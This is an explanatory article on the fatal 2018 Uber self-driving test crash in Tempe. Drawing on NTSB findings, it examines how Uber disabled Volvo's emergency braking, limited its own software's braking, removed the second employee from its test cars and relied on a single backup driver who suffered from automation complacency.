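# Uber's 2018 Tempe crash and the decision to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking

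## The crash and the safeguards in the car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue, where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. One Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat as backup driver, but she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Herzberg died at the scene and Vasquez was unhurt. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

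The car came from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), the division that built and tested the company's self-driving cars. Uber set it up in 2015 with headquarters in Pittsburgh, and by the time of the crash it employed more than 1,000 people. Its Tempe centre kept 40 of these Volvos and employed 254 people to supervise them from inside. The cars carried no passengers while driving themselves, because Uber ATG had ended its free rides in November 2017 to concentrate on development. They drove set routes to test the software and collect data for improving it. Herzberg died on one of these routes, an 11.2-mile loop through downtown Tempe that the fleet had already driven about 50,000 times.

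These figures come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department all took part in the investigation as parties, so much of what the public knows about the inside of the car came from Uber or Volvo. The investigators could check some of this information. They compared Uber's record of the car's movements with Volvo's own recorders and found that the two agreed, but they had no similar way to check Uber's reasons.

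The NTSB accepted that software under development will make mistakes. In its view, self-driving cars are different because their developers let some of those mistakes happen on public roads, so the developers have to plan for them with several layers of safety redundancy, meaning independent protections that still work when another one fails.

### Who is driving

The Volvo carried two kinds of automation, one from the factory and one from Uber.

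The factory kind is driver assistance, which helps a person who is driving and stays responsible for the car, for instance by keeping a set distance from the vehicle in front or braking just before a collision. The industry and its regulators use the six levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering body. Its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), lists automatic emergency braking as driver assistance. The chart's rule for all such features is "You are driving", even with your feet off the pedals.

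Uber's system was an automated driving system. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, uses that term for systems that are meant, once mature, to do all the driving without a driver's involvement, within the conditions they are designed for. On a mapped route, Uber's system changed lanes, overtook, turned, and stopped at traffic lights and stop signs. The NTSB judged that Uber ATG intended it to reach Level 4 on the SAE scale, at which nobody in the car has to be ready to take over.

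In March 2018 Uber was still working towards a car that would need no driver, and the prototype needed somebody's attention all the time. Vasquez, in the front seat, did not have her hands and feet busy as an ordinary driver does, but she had to watch a car that mostly drove itself well enough and be ready to drive it at any instant.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes factory emergency braking from its six levels of driving automation, because such braking steps in only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Avoiding crashes is, by contrast, part of what an automated driving system does. Under the standard, vehicles at any level may also have separate crash-avoidance features. The definitions therefore gave Uber no reason to choose between the Volvo's emergency braking and its own; if it had to choose,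 that was because of how this particular car was engineered.

### What could have stopped the car

Volvo's factory system, City Safety, combined forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an imminent collision ahead, with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. The version in the test car could detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. According to the NTSB, it could slow the car by as much as 28 mph to prevent a collision with a pedestrian or make it less severe, at speeds of up to 43 mph. Uber's car was travelling just above that range, at 44 to 45 mph, for most of the last six seconds before the crash, which affects any estimate of what City Safety would have achieved.

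Uber's software handled ordinary braking quite differently. It combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object it found as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's planned motion, usually by slowing or steering gently. It would not brake for an object that it predicted would stay out of the car's lane, even if the sensors had detected the object clearly.

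Two measurements, braking force and jerk, help explain what happened when gentle braking was not enough. Engineers often express braking force in g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object, 9.8 metres per second squared. An unhurried stop at a red light takes about 0.2 g. The most a car can manage on a good dry road is about 1 g, at which the seat belt has to hold the driver back with a force equal to the driver's own weight. Jerk is the rate at which the braking changes, in metres per second cubed. Someone standing on a bus can lean against quite firm braking if it builds up over a couple of seconds, but falls over if the same force arrives all at once, because the jerk is higher.

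Uber's software limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up (jerk). It capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, and jerk at 5 metres per second cubed. Tempe police calculated that the car could have averaged 0.92 g on that stretch of road. The jerk limit also lengthened the stopping distance. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, and a car that starts at 45 mph covers about 26 metres (85 feet) in that time. Its total stopping distance works out to roughly 42 metres, compared with 29 metres if it braked at 0.71 g from the start.

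The software treated a situation as an emergency if it called for harder or more sudden braking than these limits allowed. It first applied action suppression, holding back its braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. This also gave the backup driver a chance to take over, though no sound signaled the start of the pause. If the danger remained after the pause and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the software braked, up to those limits. If braking within the limits could not prevent it, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not use mitigation braking, which means braking hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

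The first outcome must have been the rarer one for anything standing in the road. An emergency was by definition a case in which the car could not avoid a collision within the limits, and a second without braking brought it closer. Braking within the limits could then succeed only if something had changed, for example if a pedestrian had stepped back or the software had corrected its estimate.

The remaining safeguard was the backup driver, whom the NTSB calls the "vehicle operator". Uber ATG's procedures told this person to watch the road and the system, to keep both hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and to take control in an emergency. Any touch of the brake, accelerator or steering wheel gave the driver control. The driver also had to note unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee in the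 front passenger seat had done most of the note-taking on a laptop. The NTSB counted this employee as a safeguard too, because a second person might notice a hazard and their presence reminded the driver of the task.

On the night of the crash the safeguards stood as follows.

| Safeguard | State on 18 March 2018 |
|---|---|
| City Safety | Off, as it always was when Uber's software drove |
| Ordinary braking by Uber's software | Working, but the software predicted no collision until 1.2 seconds before impact |
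| Emergency response of Uber's software | Restricted to a one-second pause, then an alert and gradual slowing |
| Backup driver | In the seat, looking down until about a second before impact |
| Second employee | Gone from the car since autumn 2017 |

The car was less well protected than the table suggests. Both kinds of braking in Uber's software relied on the same analysis of the road, so a single mistake about where Herzberg was going disabled the first and delayed the second. Volvo's City Safety would have analyzed the road independently, using its own radar and camera. With City Safety off and the passenger seat empty, Vasquez was the only safeguard that did not depend on Uber's software being right.

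### Two restrictions on emergency braking

Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking and, in a separate decision, restricted emergency braking in its own software. News reports almost immediately treated the two decisions as one.

The confusion goes back to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018. One paragraph describes City Safety and the Volvo's other assistance functions and notes, without giving a reason, that all of them were disabled when the computer drove. A later paragraph describes what Uber's software did in the last seconds before the crash. It then reports that, according to Uber, emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. That sentence concerns Uber's own braking, but readers have to infer this from the context and from a footnote defining an emergency manoeuvre "in Uber's self-driving system".

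Few reporters on a deadline would have distinguished Uber's decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking from its decision to disable emergency braking by its own software. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), a Bloomberg story from the day the preliminary report was released, said that Uber disabled Volvo's system to reduce erratic behaviour, which was the reason for the second decision. MIT Technology Review's *Uber’s autonomous vehicle saw pedestrian six seconds before fatal accident* also described a single disabled system, and said it would have reacted about 1.3 seconds before impact. But 1.3 seconds was the preliminary figure for when Uber's software determined that it needed to brake hard, and it doesn't show when Volvo's system, City Safety, would have acted.

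The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from later in the investigation, covers Uber's braking software and Volvo's City Safety in separate sections, with different reasons for each. For its own software, Uber cited false alarms. For City Safety, both Uber and Volvo cited radars that used the same frequencies and a brake module with no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. The report also shows that Uber's software could brake quite firmly, up to a limit of 0.71 g, so "not enabled" had been too broad a description of it.

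Switching off Volvo's City Safety was a separate decision from restricting how Uber's own software could brake. Leaving City Safety on would have added a second system with its own sensors. Lifting the restrictions would have let the same Uber software brake harder, but only from 1.2 seconds before impact, after more than four seconds of wrongly predicting where Herzberg was going. Uber ATG wrote the restrictions into its own software, but it needed Volvo's cooperation to switch off City Safety. Volvo gave it the access that let the factory systems shut down automatically whenever Uber's system took over.

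Volvo's City Safety system was in working order and was active in the same car whenever a person drove. When Uber's software drove, City Safety was off, and the software had to avoid collisions along with the rest of the driving. But Uber built that software to leave the hardest stops to the backup driver, and the company told the NTSB that it relied on an attentive operator to step in when the system failed. Judging whether a person replaced the machine's protection, and who made that decision and why, requires knowing how Uber and Volvo arrived at each restriction and what Uber did to make sure the operator could do the job.

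## 2016 to early 2018: why the car would not make an emergency stop

Uber ATG's first test cars were Ford Fusion sedans, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The Volvos came from an August 2016 agreement in which Uber and Volvo set up a jointly owned project to build "base vehicles" for developing driverless cars. When Uber took its trial to San Francisco that December, Volvo Cars (2016) called the vehicles "specially converted" XC90s.

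The car that killed Herzberg came to Uber with Volvo's own driver-assistance systems, contrary to a 2016 report that these cars arrived without them. The NTSB found that, under Uber's equipment, it was a factory-built 2017 XC90, a model on which City Safety was standard. Uber therefore had factory emergency braking in its cars from the start and had to deliberately engineer a way to shut it off.

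### What Uber switched off

City Safety's limits depended on what was in front of the car.

| In the car's path | What City Safety could do |
|---|---|
| A vehicle, moving or stopped | Prevent a collision at a closing speed of up to 31 mph, and soften one above that |
| A cyclist | Take up to 30 mph off the car's speed, when travelling at up to 43 mph |
| A pedestrian | Take up to 28 mph off the car's speed, when travelling at up to 43 mph |

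A Volvo doing 25 mph might stop in time for a pedestrian standing in the road. At 40 mph it would still hit the person, but it would have slowed to 12 mph if City Safety managed its full reduction. Because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, it would have lost about nine-tenths of that energy before the impact. Uber's speed cap for its tests in Tempe, 45 mph, was just outside City Safety's speed range for pedestrians.

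The backup driver started Uber's software by pulling up a red knob on the centre console and pressing a silver button behind it. This automatically shut off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, along with its adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping and road-departure warning. The airbags and seat belt tensioners stayed on. Volvo's systems came back on when the driver took over or pushed the knob back down.

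On Vasquez's last trip, Uber's software disengaged about 19 minutes before the crash. Vasquez took over and switched the software on again ten seconds later. If the arrangement worked as the NTSB describes, City Safety was on for those ten seconds and off from then until the crash.

Oddly, the car had independent emergency braking when a person was driving and had a reason to look at the road, but lost it when the same person only had to watch. The shutdown was part of the car's design, not a choice made by backup drivers. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed and knew that Uber's software would drive without City Safety, but the NTSB attributes the decision to Uber ATG.

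### Radars and brakes

Uber and Volvo both told the NTSB that the radars and the brake module made the two systems incompatible.

Uber had mounted eight radars around the car, two of them facing forward, and City Safety had its own radar covering the same stretch of road. They all used the same frequencies. A radar detects objects by sending out radio waves and timing the echoes, so if it picks up another radar's signal, it can process that signal as an echo of its own. It may then register a nonexistent object or lose track of a real one. Uber and Volvo thought such errors were highly likely. An error could make City Safety brake for a nonexistent object or Uber's software plan around one.

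Both systems would also have had to work through the same brake module, which had no rule for choosing between them if Uber's software called for gentle slowing while City Safety called for an emergency stop. Always favoring the harder command could have made things worse, because Uber's software might have been steering around the obstacle, and a sudden stop partway through could be dangerous. Someone had to work out which system should take priority in which situation.

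These engineering problems were real, and the NTSB accepted that Uber was responding to "technical complexities". But they justify some parts of the shutdown better than others. A forward collision warning sends no command to the brakes, so the brake module was no reason to switch it off. Only the radar problem applied to the warning, and that problem came from equipment Uber had added. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, agreed priorities for the brakes with Volvo, and had City Safety running alongside its software within nine months.

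The systems were incompatible in the car as Uber and Volvo had built it. It is not known whether the companies looked for a fix before March 2018. The NTSB's final report and its technical report on the automation cite no test that measured the interference and no estimate of what removing it would have cost. A company in a hurry could reasonably have put off such work during a few months of testing on a closed track, but putting it off for tens of thousands of trips through a city is harder to defend, unless something else in the car replaced City Safety.

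### Why no safety standard stood in the way

Federal motor vehicle safety standards set minimum requirements for new cars and their equipment. In 2018, none covered forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking or automated driving systems. Volvo could lawfully have sold the XC90 without City Safety, so Uber broke no standard by switching it off. Uber also broke no standard by adding its own sensors and computers. According to Uber, everything the standards did require kept working while its software drove the car.

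Federal guidance was no stricter. In September 2017, NHTSA issued a policy that listed 12 safety topics, including how a car detects and responds to objects, and invited developers to submit a report on how they handled these topics. The reports were voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve or reject them. Uber submitted its first report in November 2018.

Arizona had allowed testing since August 2015, without an application, on the condition that somebody inside the car or elsewhere could direct its movement if necessary. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor issued a new order requiring a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars had somebody inside, so Uber filed nothing. Uber did not need official approval to switch off City Safety and had no duty to tell officials about it.

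### The rule in Uber's software

With City Safety off, any automatic emergency stop had to come from Uber's own software. According to the NTSB, when a danger called for more than the software's limits on braking and jerk, the software began action suppression, the silent one-second pause. After the pause, it braked up to those limits only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

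Suppose a pedestrian is standing still in the lane and the car has no room to steer around them. At 45 mph, a car braking within Uber's limits needs about 42 metres to stop. If the software recognizes the danger at 45 metres, the situation is not an emergency, and the car stops with more than 2 metres to spare.

If the software recognizes the danger at 40 metres, braking within its limits can no longer prevent the collision, so it waits one second, in which the car covers 20 metres. The remaining 20 metres are far too short to avoid the collision, so it sounds the alert and slows the car gradually. The NTSB does not give the rate of slowing. If it was about 0.2 g, as in an unhurried stop at a red light, the car hits the pedestrian at about 40 mph. If the software had instead braked within its limits as soon as it recognized the danger, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 13 mph.

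A difference of five metres therefore decides whether the car stops completely or hits at close to full speed, unless the backup driver acts. At 40 metres the driver has two seconds before impact, and the alert comes one second later. A driver who waited for it would have almost no time to find the hazard, move a foot to the brake and slow the car, so Uber's design worked only if the driver had already seen the danger without help.

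A moving pedestrian could walk clear of the car's path during the pause, and the software could then stop treating the situation as an emergency without having braked. This was one of the pause's purposes, and it would have avoided a needless hard stop when a hazard really did pass by itself.

### The case for restraint

Uber said it used action suppression because of false alarms. The software could detect a danger that did not exist and make the car perform an extreme manoeuvre. An unnecessary hard stop can itself cause a rear-end collision. If another car is following one second behind at 45 mph and its driver takes a second and a half to react, it will hit the car in front if both brake equally hard to a standstill.

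False alarms were evidently common enough to worry about. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of Uber ATG for an article in November 2018, and several described software that reacted to things that were not there. Shadows of tree branches came up for weeks at the meetings where managers ranked problems. One engineer said the software sometimes mistook the shadows for moving objects, and the car would stop or call for remote assistance. Another employee said piles of leaves could confuse the software. An Uber spokesperson denied that the cars stopped for shadows and said they stopped for actual branches in the road.

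An engineer who knows that the software detects objects that aren't there has good reason not to let it brake hard in traffic. The NTSB conceded that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected to combining this pause with a design that would not brake hard when braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

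The false-alarm argument does not explain that refusal. By the end of the pause, the software had spent a second checking the hazard and still detected it. Uber let the car brake at up to 0.71 g on that detection if braking would prevent the collision, but not if it would only reduce the speed of impact, although the pedestrian was no less likely to be real. Uber could have argued that an object that appears suddenly at close range may be more likely to be a sensor error than one the car has been approaching for some time, and that unavoidable collisions would tend to involve the sudden kind. But the NTSB records no such argument from Uber, and a person who steps out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly.

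False alarms also do not explain why the pause began without an alert. A needless chime can annoy a driver, and repeated ones can teach the driver to ignore the sound, but a chime does not cause a rear-end collision. Uber held back the alert for the same second as the brakes, so the backup driver had to judge whether a danger was real without any sign that the software had detected one.

Uber's distrust of its own software was also a reason to want a second system that did not share the software's faults. Volvo's City Safety was such a system, developed to brake in ordinary traffic for ordinary customers. Uber could have left it on to handle emergency stops while keeping the experimental software gentle. Because City Safety was off, the restriction on Uber's software meant that sometimes no system in the car would brake hard.

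### What the fleet's record can support

The records Uber gave the NTSB list 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 involving test cars that were driving themselves, not counting the Tempe crash.

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| The test car hit something | 2 |
| A passing pedestrian damaged a stopped test car | 2 |

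Two-thirds of the incidents were rear-end strikes, as one would expect if the cars braked when other drivers saw no reason to. This fits Uber's worry about sudden stops, but the strikes could also have come from inattentive drivers running into cautious cars at red lights. The NTSB does not give the test cars' movements before each collision, so the list doesn't show how many of the 25 followed a hard stop, or how many of those stops were mistaken.

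The list also leaves out mileage, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate or compare the cars with human drivers on the same streets. It doesn't date the individual crashes, and the published totals cover all 18 months together, so they don't show whether rear-end strikes became rarer after Uber restricted emergency braking. A drop would have been decent evidence that the restriction did some good.

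Every test car had at least one person in it whose job was to take over, and when that person did so in time, there was no crash to record. The two cases in which a test car hit something therefore don't prove that the software rarely missed a hazard, either. Judging the software would require knowing how often backup drivers had to brake or steer, and what would have happened if they had not.

Short (2019), in *report ubers software flaws led to fatal crash*, described those two cases as crashes in which the cars may not have identified objects in the road. This could be true of one, in which a test car struck a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane, though the NTSB does not state whether the software had detected it. The description does not fit the other, in which the backup driver saw an oncoming vehicle enter the test car's lane, took control, steered away and hit a parked car.

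### The chief executive's ride

False alarms may not have been Uber's only reason for limiting emergency braking. Business Insider, which also saw internal emails, meeting notes and other documents, reported that the leaders of Uber ATG were preparing a demonstration ride for Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive in 2017. The division was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year and trailed its competitors, and press reports suggested that Khosrowshahi should close it. Its leaders wanted to show progress, so they planned the ride for about April 2018 and a large public demonstration for the end of the year.

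In November 2017, according to the article, a member of the product team circulated a document asking engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics" and limiting the year-end demonstration to one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. A few weeks afterwards, they restored some of the swerving ability, but not the hard braking.

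All of this concerns Uber's own software. The engineers wrote that "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation", meaning on the road. A plan is the path and speed that the software intends for the car, and the NTSB calls suppressing it "action suppression". The email probably records Uber introducing or tightening that rule, although the NTSB gives no date for either. The article also mentions that Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking, City Safety, but none of the emails it describes links that system to passenger comfort. The only recorded reasons for disabling it concern the radars and the brake module.

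The article and the NTSB agree on the engineers' stated motive. The reason given in the email was that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other road users, which is close to what Uber later told investigators about false alarms. They differ on how far the restriction went. Business Insider wrote that the car could not brake hard at all, the same overstatement as in the NTSB's preliminary report. The NTSB's reports do not mention the ride, but this is weak evidence against it because the investigators took their account of the reasons from Uber.

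The two-day gap between the product document and the announcement suggests that concern for the ride may have influenced the decision, and one employee told Business Insider that gentler reactions might also make for a smoother ride. But engineers usually need more than two days to conceive, agree and announce a change to a car's emergency behaviour, so they may well have been working on it before the document arrived. The return of some swerving also counts a little against comfort as the main motive, because passengers dislike being thrown sideways too. Uber had stopped carrying the public in self-driving mode that same month, so if anybody was thinking about passengers' comfort in the test cars that winter, it was presumably with future demonstrations in mind.

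The software's design cannot show whether the engineers were worried about safety or comfort, because a mistaken hard stop both endangers the car behind and is unpleasant for the passenger. An engineer worried about either would have made the same change. Evidence of how the engineers had weighed the problem before November, or that someone had asked for the change to protect the ride, would help, but Business Insider reported neither. Its sources disagreed. Some believed the leadership was pushing for a smooth ride to make the car seem further along than it was, while others blamed poor communication and thought the mistakes were less conscious.

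The documents indicate that Uber ATG was under pressure to produce smooth rides when its engineers restricted emergency braking, and that the restriction helped make rides smoother. The engineers gave safety as their reason, and the state of the software makes that believable. The claim that they acted to please the chief executive is an inference by some of their colleagues.

### Did anyone assess the risk?

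In their email, the engineers compared the danger of a sudden manoeuvre with the danger of doing without one, and judged the manoeuvre worse. They warned that emergency actions were risky if the backup driver "does not take over in time", for example to cancel a mistaken stop. Their reasoning had a gap, because the plan depended on the same driver taking over in time when the danger was real. A driver too slow to correct the software's false alarms would also be too slow to make the emergency stops that the software no longer made.

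A fuller assessment would have estimated how often the software raised false alarms, how often it encountered real emergencies, and how often a backup driver would miss one. No estimates like these appear in the NTSB's reports, either for the restriction on Uber's software or for the shutdown of City Safety. Uber ATG had a technical team for system safety, which may have done such a study without it becoming public.

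According to the NTSB, Uber ATG had no formal safety plan, no separate division for operational safety and no safety manager. The head of operations handled a safety manager's duties while also running the tests, and had no experience in safety management. For guidance on safety, the division relied on Uber's company values, which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets."

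Uber conceded that it had no formal safety plan but said its policies, procedures and engineering practices could together count as one (techyes, *Uber self driving crash death reason ntsb documents*, 2019, reposted from The Verge). A company can handle many risks well without a formal plan, but a collection of separate practices is poorly suited to catching a danger that arises from several decisions at once.

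The danger here came from a combination of separate decisions. City Safety was off because its radar and brake commands could conflict with Uber's. Uber had limited its own software's braking because of false alarms. In the autumn of 2017, weeks before the engineers' email, Uber had also taken the second employee out of the car. Each decision had its own reason and looked tolerable as long as some other protection remained. Someone had to consider these decisions together and ask what would stop the car if the software misjudged a pedestrian while the driver was looking away. One engineer told Business Insider that a team at Uber ATG might not know that another team had disabled a feature.

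Uber's training course for backup drivers used motorized dummies to imitate pedestrians, including ones who crossed away from crosswalks, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians on the road. But the software's designers had not included jaywalking among the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian.

After the crash, Uber audited itself. The recommendations the NTSB lists from this audit included building risk management into every phase of operations before the cars returned to the road, and having an independent system that would brake automatically during testing when a collision was imminent.

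## October 2017 to March 2018: relying on one backup driver

Because City Safety was off and Uber's own software restricted hard braking, the backup driver was responsible for emergency stops. Uber ATG did not require backup drivers to have professional driving experience. Applicants had to be at least 21, have one to three years of driving experience and few recent traffic offences, and pass a background check and a written test. Vasquez, who joined in June 2017, had previously moderated online content and driven part-time for Uber's ride service.

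### Watching a car drive

A backup driver had to take control if the car ran a red light, strayed into another lane, left its route or did anything else unsafe, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. The rest of the time, the driver watched with hands and foot hovering over the controls.

The driver also had to "tag" events on the tablet, including notable things outside the car, such as a stopped school bus, odd behaviour by the software and equipment faults. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches. After a takeover, it showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for a harmless oddity. Uber asked the driver to press one if possible. Tagging therefore required some of the driver's attention just after a takeover, when the driver had only begun to steer.

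Vasquez's regular shift ran from 4 pm to 2:30 am, four nights a week, with one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks. Uber allowed up to four and a half hours of continuous driving before a compulsory break but recommended stopping sooner. By the night of the crash, Vasquez had spent 152 hours supervising the car while it drove itself. She had made 73 of the fleet's roughly 50,000 trips around the Tempe loop, covering more than 800 miles.

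Two former backup drivers described the work to CityLab (2018) in the days after the crash. Ryan Kelley had driven in Pittsburgh, and an anonymous driver had worked the same loop as Vasquez in Tempe. Both said solitude and repetition made it hard to concentrate. The Tempe driver said an hour or two could go by without a takeover, and a driver would start to think that "if anything happens, the car is going to react." Uber had dismissed both men, Kelley for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputes, and the Tempe driver for using his phone in a moving car. The dismissals gave both men reasons to blame the job, but the Tempe driver had at least given in to the temptation he described.

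His belief about the car was wrong in the cases that mattered most, since Uber's software would not brake hard for a collision it could no longer avoid. But the mistake was understandable, because he had seen the car brake for steam rising from a hole in the road, and someone who has seen that will probably expect it to stop for a person. Drivers may have concluded from the software's false alarms that it erred on the side of stopping.

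### Three weeks of training

Uber ATG's training course lasted at least three weeks. In the first week, trainees spent three days in a classroom learning policies and procedures, then two days getting to know the car and driving it manually. In the second week, they practised on a closed course and on public roads, where instructors taught them to handle the car in critical situations and to anticipate aggressive drivers, cyclists and animals. That week's jaywalking drills with motorized dummies were meant to make trainees scan for pedestrians both on and off crosswalks. Trainees also learned to operate the automated driving system, studied its limitations, and had to pass a written test and a driving test before going further.

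In the final week, an experienced driver accompanied each trainee on public roads and then either approved the trainee or asked for more training. Vasquez passed every stage in July 2017.

This training was reasonable preparation for reacting to a hazard, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. But a trainee on a closed course expects a dummy to step out within minutes, while a driver in Tempe might go a hundred hours before facing a similar hazard. Uber told investigators that the hovering posture was meant to promote vigilance as well as allow a quick takeover. It keeps a foot near the brake, but a driver can hover over the pedals while looking at a phone.

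### From two employees to one

When Vasquez started, two employees had to be in the car whenever it drove itself, and Uber ATG trained her for both jobs. In September and October 2017, the company merged the two jobs into one. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October, and she carried her last passenger that same month.

Uber told the NTSB that it made the change because it could then put more test cars on the road and because the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do. With one person per car instead of two, the same staff could run twice as many cars. Uber was expanding its testing quickly at the time. CityLab, citing a New York Times report on internal documents, wrote that the fleet reached its first million self-driven miles by September 2017, about a year after public testing began, and its second million by December.

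An Uber spokesperson gave CityLab a somewhat different account of the tagging. She said that after testing the idea, the company felt it could do the second person's work by reviewing the car's logs once it had returned to base. If the logs were enough, the driver did not need to touch a tablet. Perhaps the tags showed engineers which parts of the logs to examine, but then the driver was still doing part of a second job that required looking away from the road. One software engineer, quoted in Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, compared it to drivers "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time", though that figure is an impression, not a measurement. Tagging did not distract Vasquez before the crash, because the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

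The larger disagreement is over the second employee's role. Uber's spokesperson said that keeping the car safe had always been the driver's job and never the second employee's, but the NTSB counted the second employee as a safeguard.

Uber's own instructions support the NTSB here. They told the second employee to identify abnormal driving by the car, call out road signs, help with navigation and talk to the operations centre. An employee calling out road signs had to watch the road, and so could also warn the driver of a hazard. Kelley said his partners used to watch the sidewalks for people about to step into traffic, and that having company helped him stay alert.

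Uber may still have been right about the formal division of responsibility, since the second employee had no brake pedal and spent some of the time looking at a laptop. No published figures compare the performance of cars with one and two employees, so how much protection was lost is a matter of judgment. J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who tests automated cars on closed tracks, told CityLab that he always has a second person in the car. Uber's description of the role helps explain how the company could give up that protection so easily. If the second employee only took notes, a better way of taking notes could fully replace them, and Uber had no reason to ask what else would be lost.

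### Who watched the drivers

Each test car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber ATG could have checked whether drivers were following their training. Managers told the NTSB that they reviewed the recordings at random, but Uber could not document how often because it kept a record only when a check found a violation. It conceded that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that somebody had broken a rule.

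Between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy. Uber ATG dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules put any physical use of a phone while operating a test car in the most serious category, for which the penalty was dismissal. The company described its policy to CityLab as zero tolerance. Some of the nine who stayed may have done something milder, such as touching a phone at a red light, though the policy prohibited dialling and texting at red lights too.

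The 18 cases show that Uber knew its backup drivers sometimes looked at their phones when they were meant to be watching the road. They don't show how common this was among the company's backup drivers, who numbered about 400 across its test cities by March 2018. Uber normally checked a driver only after receiving a report, so it would usually have missed phone use that nobody reported.

Uber encouraged drivers to report themselves and each other. A colleague in the passenger seat was best placed to notice a driver using a phone, and after October 2017 that seat was empty. Removing the second person therefore probably weakened the supervision of drivers as well as the monitoring of the road. If managers mostly opened the recordings after a tip, regular checks of the video became more important once fewer people could give one. The NTSB found no sign that Uber made these checks more often.

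No colleague had reported Vasquez, Uber had never disciplined her, and she received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, her first months alone in the car. Uber based the bonus on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Investigators found no evidence that anybody at Uber had looked at her video before the crash, and her supervisor did not mention having done so. Her clean record is therefore weak evidence of how she behaved on the road.

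Better checks would have taken little time. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 drivers, or about 16 each. A supervisor who watched ten minutes of each driver's video every week would have spent less than three hours a week on it. On her last trip Vasquez looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and if she had done anything like that on earlier shifts, ten minutes of video would have shown it.

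Uber did have a phone policy, which instructors covered in the first week of training, and posters by the drivers' lounge told staff not to use phones in the left seat. Vasquez signed a general agreement to follow the driver policies, but no separate document on phones.

### Why rare failures make people worse at watching

Psychologists call poor monitoring of an automated system "automation complacency". The NTSB cites studies that found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and notes that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. People can therefore become worse at supervising a system as it becomes more reliable. This can happen in at least two ways: they may keep looking but miss a failure, or they may stop looking.

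People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even in simple tasks without automation. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a classic laboratory experiment in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The rare targets were no harder to see, but people had become used to answering that nothing was there, which was nearly always correct.

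Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, examined whether the same is true of dangers on the road. They analyzed five online experiments in which licensed drivers watched third-of-a-second dashboard camera clips and judged whether they would need to act immediately to avoid a collision. In most of the experiments, 16 people each did one session in which half of the clips contained a hazard and another in which 4% did. They were less likely to report a hazard when hazards were rare. Song and Wolfe also looked separately at the quarter of hazards that other drivers had rated most dangerous. People missed these less often overall, but still about twice as often when hazards were rare as when they were common.

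The evidence for the most dangerous hazards is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The result for those hazards was statistically clear only in the experiment that told people after every clip whether they had been right. A third of a second is also much less time than a driver usually has. The experiments are better evidence that rarity changes people's judgment than of how many pedestrians a backup driver would miss.

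Vasquez, however, was looking away from the road rather than watching it and failing to recognize a hazard. Looking away, the second kind of failure, can develop through ordinary experience. Suppose a car needs its driver once every two hours. A five-second look away at a random moment then has about one chance in 1,440 of coinciding with that need. A driver could look away hundreds of times without anything happening, and each time would seem to confirm that it was safe.

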